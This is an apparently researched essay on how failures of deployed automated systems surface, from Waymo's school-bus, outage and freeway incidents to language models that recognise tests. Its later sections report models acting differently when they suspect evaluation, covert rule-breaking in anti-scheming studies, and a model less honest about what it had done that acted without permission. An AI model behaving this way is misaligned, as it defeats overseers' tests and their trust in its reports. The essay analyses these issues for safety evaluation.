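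The incidents continued after the repair. Ekbatani (2026), in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, reports that Austin's total had reached 24 by January. At least one of the later incidents had a different immediate cause, according to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). (The NTSB, or National Transportation Safety Board, investigates transport accidents.)

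On 12 January, a Waymo car stopped for a bus in Austin. Its system detected uncertainty about whether this was a school bus with active signals and sent the question to a remote worker in Michigan. The worker incorrectly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human-driven vehicles also passed the bus.

In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the recall had worked. Most of the reported incidents had occurred after Waymo said the repair was complete, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. Later changes may have succeeded where the first repair had not, but citations depend on someone seeing the car and reporting it. A better measure would be the number of violations per thousand encounters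 with stopped buses, which Waymo could calculate from its own recordings.

### The San Francisco power cut

In December 2025, a power cut turned off traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and many Waymos stopped at the dark junctions. Head Topics, a news aggregator, reports in *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix* (2026) that at least 63 vehicles needed people to retrieve them and that one emergency vehicle waited 40 minutes, though these figures need caution.

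Dark traffic lights were a known problem. In a statement a few days later, Waymo explained that its cars treat them as four-way stops and had crossed more than 7,000 on the day of the outage. Sometimes a car sent a remote worker a request to confirm that it was safe to go. During the outage, cars sent so many requests at once that they had to wait for answers, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

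An invented example shows why tests on single cars would miss this. Suppose 1,000 cars each reach a dark junction every five minutes and ask for help at one in four. That makes 50 requests a minute, but 20 workers who take 30 seconds per request can answer only 40. The queue grows until about 200 cars are stopped in the road, each waiting about five minutes. A test with one car and one worker would pass because the worker would resolve the request in 30 seconds.

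Waymo's procedure for dark traffic lights had worked thousands of times, but during a power cut the remote-assistance system could not handle so many confirmation requests at once. Waymo said it would give its cars more information about power cuts so that they could cross with fewer confirmations. In ordinary driving, dark junctions are too rare and scattered to test this change, but a simulated outage could test it if the remote workers were included.

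### Freeway construction zones in 2026

Waymo began carrying passengers on California freeways in November 2025. The following April and May, its cars drove into closed construction zones. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026) reports at least 13 incidents, six in Phoenix and seven in San Francisco. A passenger in San Francisco told CBS News that he saw construction signs and lights, the car sped up, and the police chased it.

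Waymo stopped its freeway service in May, recalled 3,871 vehicles in June and returned to freeways in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026). It expanded its California service area in August. By then, construction zones were a known failure mode, and Waymo had issued a recall and a repair for it.

On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280 (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard" to public safety. The DMV noted that Waymo had already taken corrective action over earlier incidents in May. Waymo then suspended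 its freeway service in other states too.

The repair did not eliminate the failure. Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" and pointed out that the one on Route 101 involved no collision or injury. But outsiders can't calculate the failure rate before or after July, and so can't tell how much the repair helped, because the published counts don't include the construction zones that Waymo's cars passed correctly. If failures fell from one in 1,000 zones to one in 10,000, that would be progress, though workers could still be in danger if the fleet passed enough zones.

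The three cars at Burlingame also show how automated drivers differ from human ones. Three people who approach a confusing closure may make different decisions, but three copies of the same software are likely to make the same mistake. The cars therefore count as closer to one trial than three when applying the rule of three, although the people working behind the barrier still face three cars.

### Koopman's heavy tail

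Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon engineer who studies automated vehicle safety, gave a general reason to expect such setbacks in *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018). He criticised a simple cycle in which a company drives until something fails, repairs it and drives on. The cycle works well if a few common surprises cause most of the risk. But the surprises may have a heavy tail, meaning that a large share of the risk comes from a huge number of extremely rare situations, so repairing the failure in one of them removes almost none of the risk.

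Suppose that two companies' cars each meet ten dangerous surprises per million miles. Company A's come from ten kinds of situation, each with a rate of one per million miles. Company B's come from 10,000 kinds, each with a rate of one per billion miles. Both companies repair every kind perfectly after its first appearance:

| Miles driven | A: kinds repaired | A: risk remaining | B: kinds repaired | B: risk remaining |
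|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 6 | 37% | 10 | 99.9% |
| 10 million | 10 | Under 0.01% | 100 | 99% |
| 100 million | 10 | Almost none | 952 | 90% |
| 1 billion | 10 | Almost none | 6,321 | 37% |

After 100 million miles, B has had 95 times as many repairs as A but still has 90% of its original risk. A long list of repairs therefore doesn't show that a car has become much safer.

Koopman concluded that a car also needs to detect when a situation is unfamiliar and stay safe without identifying it. This would protect it against many rare situations at once. Waymo's cars partly do this, but the protection can fail. In Austin, a car requested help and received the wrong answer, and during the power cut, cars waited too long for an answer. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), cars that detected possibly impassable floodwater on faster roads might slow down without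 stopping.

Waymo responded to the flooding by restricting where its cars could drive in bad weather and updating their maps. Every affected vehicle had both changes by 20 April 2026. Such a restriction can guard against many variants of a failure before engineers understand them all, but only if it covers the right roads. In May, Waymo paused service in Texas and Georgia because its cars were entering flooded streets.

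### Does the safety record answer the argument?

The strongest evidence in the developers' favor is that these surprises have caused few serious injuries. A car that responds wrongly to a school bus can still detect a child and brake. In the recall report, Waymo stresses that the sensors for avoiding people and collisions remained fully functional as its cars passed the buses. Injuries need not have a heavy tail just because strange situations do, if a general ability to avoid collisions works in most of those situations.

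One repair can also cover more than the case that prompted it. If engineers improve how the software interprets temporary barriers, it may handle hundreds of new layouts. The table is based on the assumption that every kind of case needs its own repair, so it overstates the difficulty for a system that generalises well.

Evidence that Waymo's cars are improving is weaker than evidence that they crash less than people do. An analysis in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that Waymo's crashes per million miles are falling, even though its crashes in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company added cars. Waymo's published reduction in serious-injury crashes has also risen, from 92% to 94% after 220 million miles and then to 95%. But these figures are cumulative and based on so few crashes that one more would have lowered the latest to 93%.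 For all injury crashes, the reduction was 80% after 7.1 million miles and 82% after 271.3 million, although changes in the method make the two hard to compare.

A system with a low injury rate can also have a heavy tail of very severe events. If an unlisted situation killed several people once in every billion miles, there would be about a 76% chance that it would not occur in 271 million miles. Neither the crash totals nor the recalls can show whether such situations exist.

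Waymo could provide a better test of Koopman's argument by publishing quarterly counts of miles driven and of safety events that were the first of their kind. It would need to report streets it has served for years separately from freeways and new cities, since expansion brings new situations even if the software is improving. The argument would look weaker if first-of-a-kind events became steadily rarer on the streets Waymo has served longest. If they kept appearing there at nearly the same rate after hundreds of repairs, the company would have to rely more on restricting where its cars drive and on safe responses to situations they do not recognise.

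## Failures that stay hidden, and the dispute over learning by deployment

Outsiders know about Waymo's mistakes because bus cameras, passengers and police recorded them. Other failures happen where no outsider records them, or cause serious harm before anyone can learn from them.

### Failures that use reveals late or never

Some failures are so rare that a trial will probably miss them, but so severe that even one is unacceptable. The failure that caused a Cruise car to drag a pedestrian was probably too rare for test driving to reveal, so the company learned about it only after the pedestrian was injured.

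If a harm takes years to appear, a shorter trial will miss it however many people take part. From the 1940s, American doctors prescribed the synthetic hormone DES to pregnant women to prevent miscarriage. In *Adenocarcinoma of the Vagina* (1971), Herbst, Ulfelder and Poskanzer studied eight young women with a rare cancer. The mothers of seven had taken DES during pregnancy, compared with none of the 32 mothers in a control group. Doctors noticed the cases partly because this cancer was almost unknown in women so young. If DES had made a common illness slightly more common, the link might have stayed hidden much longer.

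Complaints can't reveal a harm that is too small for any one person to notice, even if the total is large. Volkswagen sold about 482,000 diesel cars in the United States with software that cut emissions only during official tests. *Impact of the Volkswagen emissions control defeat device on US public health* (Barrett, Speth and colleagues, 2015) estimated that the extra pollution would cause about 59 early deaths. No doctor could say which deaths these were, because the pollution only slightly raised each person's risk of diseases that were already common. Researchers discovered the excess emissions by measuring exhaust on the road.

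Tests of a single system also miss faults that arise between systems. Eisen (2011), in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, describes two booksellers whose software set prices automatically. One program charged 0.9983 times the other seller's price, and the other charged 1.270589 times the first seller's. Each round of updates therefore multiplied both prices by

0.9983 · 1.270589 ≈ 1.27.

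At that rate, a $100 book reaches $23.7 million after 52 rounds. Either program would have seemed reasonable if the other seller had set prices by hand. Copies of one system can also interact badly, as Waymo's cars did when they all asked for help during the power cut. OpenAI now tests for one kind of interaction by having teams of its strongest models try to communicate with agents they should be isolated from, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

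Finally, a failure can stay hidden because nobody is in a position to see it. US hospitals used software that scored patients to help choose who received extra care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. The software predicted medical costs instead of illness, and the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. It predicted costs accurately for both groups, so a check against its own target showed nothing wrong. Patients who missed out had no reason to suspect the software. The researchers found the bias because they had both the scores and the patients' medical records. They calculated that correcting it would raise the share of Black patients among those selected for extra care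 from 17.7% to 46.5%.

### Models that recognise tests

Volkswagen's engineers programmed the cars to behave differently during tests. A language model can learn to recognise a test without anyone intending it, and its test results may then be a poor guide to its behaviour in use.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model recognises 80% of its tests. It misbehaves in 0.1% of those and in 5% of the tests it does not recognise. The team measures a failure rate of

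0.8 · 0.1% + 0.2 · 5% = 1.08%,

but the rate in use will be close to 5% if the model rarely mistakes users for testers. Running more tests of the same kind would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong number.

Current models can often recognise a test when someone asks them to. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 413 records of tests and 333 of real use to 12 models and asked them up to five questions about each record, such as whether the conversation was an evaluation. The models rated a test as more test-like than a real conversation in 76% to 89% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than their predecessors.

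The result is probably an upper limit on what models notice unprompted, because answering a direct question is easier than thinking to ask it. It also depends on which model wrote the conversations. In one experiment, all the models rated sessions by Claude Opus 4.5 the most natural, and which model had written a real session explained 11% of the variation in scores. Replacing the last few messages did not remove this effect, so replayed conversations may also contain traces of the older model.

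A model may detect a test without mentioning it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) examined six open-weight models and found in each an internal signal that distinguished test prompts from users' messages well above chance. But at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign that it suspected a test, and the signal hardly predicted which answers would contain one. Part of the signal may reflect differences in topic or style, since the test prompts came from a benchmark and the others from ordinary chats. Even so, a lack of such signs in a model's answers is weak evidence that it has not detected a test. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* warns that if models act on suspicions they do not express, monitoring their outputs will systematically miss this.

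Whether models behave differently when they recognise a test is harder to establish. The best-known evidence comes from *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a September 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues trained models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. In OpenAI's o3, the rate of these actions fell from 13% to 0.4% across 26 kinds of test. However, the models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers added this suspicion to the reasoning and more common when they removed it. The researchers could not rule out that recognising the tests explained part of the improvement.

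Anthropic found a similar effect in Claude Sonnet 4.5. When researchers suppressed internal features linked to fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more, as a speaker explains in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*. Heidari and colleagues report that in 2026 an outside evaluator declined to judge a leading model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested.

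Other results conflict with these. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one experiment in which adding or removing statements about being tested had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models, whose internal numbers anyone can download. It also cites work in which the effect differed between models in both size and direction. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a finding that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities.

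Differences in how models interpret a test's purpose may partly explain the disagreement. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* reports that Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning treated a prompt as a test of instruction-following than when it treated the prompt as a test of its boundaries. Recognising a test could therefore make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is.

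Models' ability to recognise tests is well established, but nobody can yet correct a test score for its effect. A developer should therefore give less weight to a good result if the model could recognise the test, and look for other evidence, such as results from monitored use.

### Why frequent replacement limits learning

Using a deployed model provides evidence about that particular model, which its developer may replace within weeks. GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old when OpenAI shelved its planned successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. She said the new model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and had not done, and would go ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI found these problems, which the old model's record could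 not have revealed, by testing the new model.

A simple calculation shows how replacement limits what a record can prove. Suppose that each version handles *m* uses before the next replaces it, and that evidence loses value by a factor *w* with each replacement. The total, measured in uses of the current version, approaches

*m*(1 + *w* + *w*² + …) = *m*/(1 − *w*).

If each version handles 10 million uses and *w* is 0.5, the record never counts for more than 20 million uses, even if the service runs for decades without a failure. By the rule of three, the company could never show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about one in 6.7 million. The 0.5 is invented, and the real figure would differ between failures. A fault in software that every version shares might carry over completely, while a behavior learned in training might disappear or get worse.

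Slow harms make the problem worse. If a harm takes two years to appear and the company releases a new model every three months, the original model's eighth successor is in use by the time the evidence arrives. The company then has to find out whether the current model causes the same harm.

Tests and monitoring methods carry over better than failure rates do, but a test can also become less reliable. Bharadwaj describes work by the AI company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute, which compared two versions of the open model OLMo that differed only in some additional training. They found more broadly that newer open-weight models more often generate statements that they are being tested, and that this makes them look safer than they are. A newer model can therefore score better on the same test without behaving any better in use.

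### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge described a more general form of this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they understand the harms, businesses and habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge gave the example of a British Royal Commission early in the twentieth century, which thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads.

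Collingridge doubted that better forecasts would solve the dilemma. He recommended choosing technologies whose mistakes people can discover quickly and correct easily. Staged release follows this advice by letting a team gather evidence while it can still withdraw the system. It works less well for harms that depend on wide or prolonged use. A team can't learn from a 1% release what happens when all schools rely on the same tutoring system. By the time they all do, a school that wants to stop may no longer have the staff to teach without it.

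### The case for learning in use

Supporters of iterative deployment want developers to release systems in small steps and learn from each. They argue mainly that some failures appear only in use, so it is better to find them while few people are exposed. OpenAI cites its long-running model as an example. Existing evaluations missed the model's unwanted behaviour, which then appeared during limited use inside the company.

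A smaller release can reduce the number of failures that occur before a team withdraws a model. Suppose a failure occurs once in 10,000 uses and the team needs three days to recognise it and withdraw the model. About three failures occur in that time if the model is used 10,000 times a day, and about 300 if it is used a million times a day. This advantage depends on the delay being the same in both cases. If the team has to wait until someone recognises a failure, the wait is longer with fewer uses a day, so a smaller release only spreads the same harm over more days.

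Even Mowshowitz, a prominent critic, argues in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* that no team of testers can bring out a model's full abilities or risks as the internet will after release. But he concludes that developers should assume others will get more out of a model than the testers did, and set safety limits accordingly.

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) also assumes that AI will develop in a series of steps, with each system providing lessons for the next. The company once expected very powerful AI to arrive in a single jump, which would have justified treating weaker systems with unusual caution, as it did with GPT-2. How far the lessons from one system apply to the next is the same question as the size of *w*. Small releases provide useful practice if each model closely resembles the last, but when a new model has abilities that the old one lacked, the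 old model's record may reveal little about the worst the new one can do.

### Who bears the risk

Critics object that developers learn by putting other people at risk. In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2016), the philosopher Ibo van de Poel treats the introduction of a new technology as an experiment on society. He lists 16 conditions for an acceptable experiment, including that the people affected know about it and can withdraw, and that a democratically legitimate body approves it.

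Most chatbot users have at least chosen to use a chatbot, though few know which version they are getting or whether they are in a trial group. Bystanders don't make even that choice. The woman whom the Cruise taxi dragged was crossing a street, and Cruise could not have obtained her consent through terms of service.

Supporters can reply that delay also harms people who have not agreed to it. If Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers do, keeping them off the road leads to more injuries. This reply is strongest when there is good evidence of a benefit and a public authority decides how much risk to accept, and weaker when the developer, who earns the revenue, makes that decision alone.

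### When a small stage limits the harm

Critics also argue that a small stage is safe only if its worst outcome is limited. The expected cost of a trial is the number of uses, multiplied by the failure rate and the cost of each failure. For 10,000 uses, a failure rate of one in 10,000 and a cost of $100 per failure, that is

10,000 · (1/10,000) · $100 = $100.

If each failure costs $1 billion, the same trial has an expected cost of $1 billion.

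| Uses in the trial | Chance of at least one failure | Expected cost at $100 each | Expected cost at $1 billion each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | $1 | $10 million |
| 10,000 | 63% | $100 | $1 billion |
| 1 million | Almost 100% | $10,000 | $100 billion |

A smaller trial makes a billion-dollar failure less likely but no less expensive. A team that cuts the trial to 100 uses has a 99% chance of seeing no failure, so it will usually learn almost nothing.

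A trial is more misleading when most failures cost little. Suppose a system fails about once in 10,000 uses, and one failure in 1,000 costs $1 billion while the rest cost $100. The expected cost of 10,000 uses is then about $1 million, but a trial of that length has only about a 0.1% chance of including an expensive failure. In the other 99.9% of trials, the team sees an average of $100 in damage and may conclude that the system is cheap to test. That estimate is too low by a factor of 10,000, for the same reason that a heavy tail of rare situations can make a car look safer than it is.

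A small stage therefore limits harm when something outside the model caps the damage from each use. For example, a refund assistant might be able to pay out at most $100 per customer, with no way for customers to trick it repeatedly. The damage also has to stay within the trial. An agent with internet access that publishes a secret or attacks another company can harm people outside the trial. Finally, the harm has to appear before the next stage begins. A two-week trial with 1,000 people won't limit a harm that takes two years to appear if everyone has the system by the third week.

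The Hugging Face incident happened during OpenAI's internal tests, before any release stage could have limited the number of users. A few weeks later, OpenAI acknowledged in its statement *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that the risks of internal development and testing grow as models become more capable. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI responded with stronger isolation, tighter network restrictions and wider monitoring. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert about a critical security boundary is false, they should now pause the activity.

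OpenAI had already accepted part of the critics' argument. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) prioritizes risks that are, among other things, severe and "instantaneous or irremediable". A company can't rely on learning from such failures after they happen, so the framework requires safeguards before deployment and, for the most dangerous capabilities, also during development.

### Competition and the length of stages

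Longer stages cost money and give rivals time to catch up. Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, argues that companies will face severe competitive pressure to give AI systems more autonomy and remove people from decisions. Safeguards also require computing power, and OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds 20% to the computing needed for the activity it covers.

Despite competition, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra and paused the training of its most capable models. It said that the pause put it at a disadvantage and that it didn't know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since called for common standards under which companies would have to prove that their safeguards are adequate each time a model is about to pass a set level of capability.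 Such standards would reduce the disadvantage of being cautious, but the proposal doesn't settle who would enforce them. OpenAI prefers to define the levels partly by how well a model predicts text, but outsiders can't verify the figures it has published for its own models.

### Safety cases before training

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe to use in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes its long use in safety-critical industries. The developer states a claim, breaks it into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. For example, to claim that a training run can't cause serious damage outside the company, a developer might argue that the model can't reach the internet, that monitors will notice if it does, and that the run will then stop. Reviewers can examine each step separately. The automatic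 shutdown failed in OpenAI's September breach, and a safety case for the run behind it would have needed evidence that the shutdown worked.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers use arguments called safety cases to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model tries tasks and is rewarded for success. OpenAI described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

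Under the OpenAI guidelines that 卜 describes in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a colleague who did not write the safety case for a training run has to look for gaps in it, estimate the risk independently, and write a dissent. The training team has to respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If nobody answers a priority alert in time, training stops automatically. A newly discovered problem that could invalidate the case, such as a security flaw, triggers a plan to pause every affected run.

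The guidelines also say developers should track evaluation awareness, meaning whether models recognise tests, and should set levels at which it would block further progress, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not use inside or outside the company. In November, however, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and from there to customers.

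A safety case requires the developer to explain why the system should be safe, not just show a clean record. But the developer can answer only the objections that it or its reviewers think of, so a safety case can still omit unknown unknowns. Much of the evidence about the model's behaviour also comes from tests that the model may recognise as tests.

Claims about containment are easier to support. OpenAI now thinks that frontier training should happen without live internet access. If that barrier holds, it blocks many kinds of harm, including some the developer didn't predict. This argument is much harder to make for a released assistant, which is useful largely because it can read websites, send messages and change files.

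Mowshowitz doubts OpenAI's proposal would be enough but thinks carrying it out in full would be a large improvement. The proposal does less to answer the objection about consent. The leaders who can veto a training run all work for OpenAI, and the people outside the company who might suffer from a failure have no vote.
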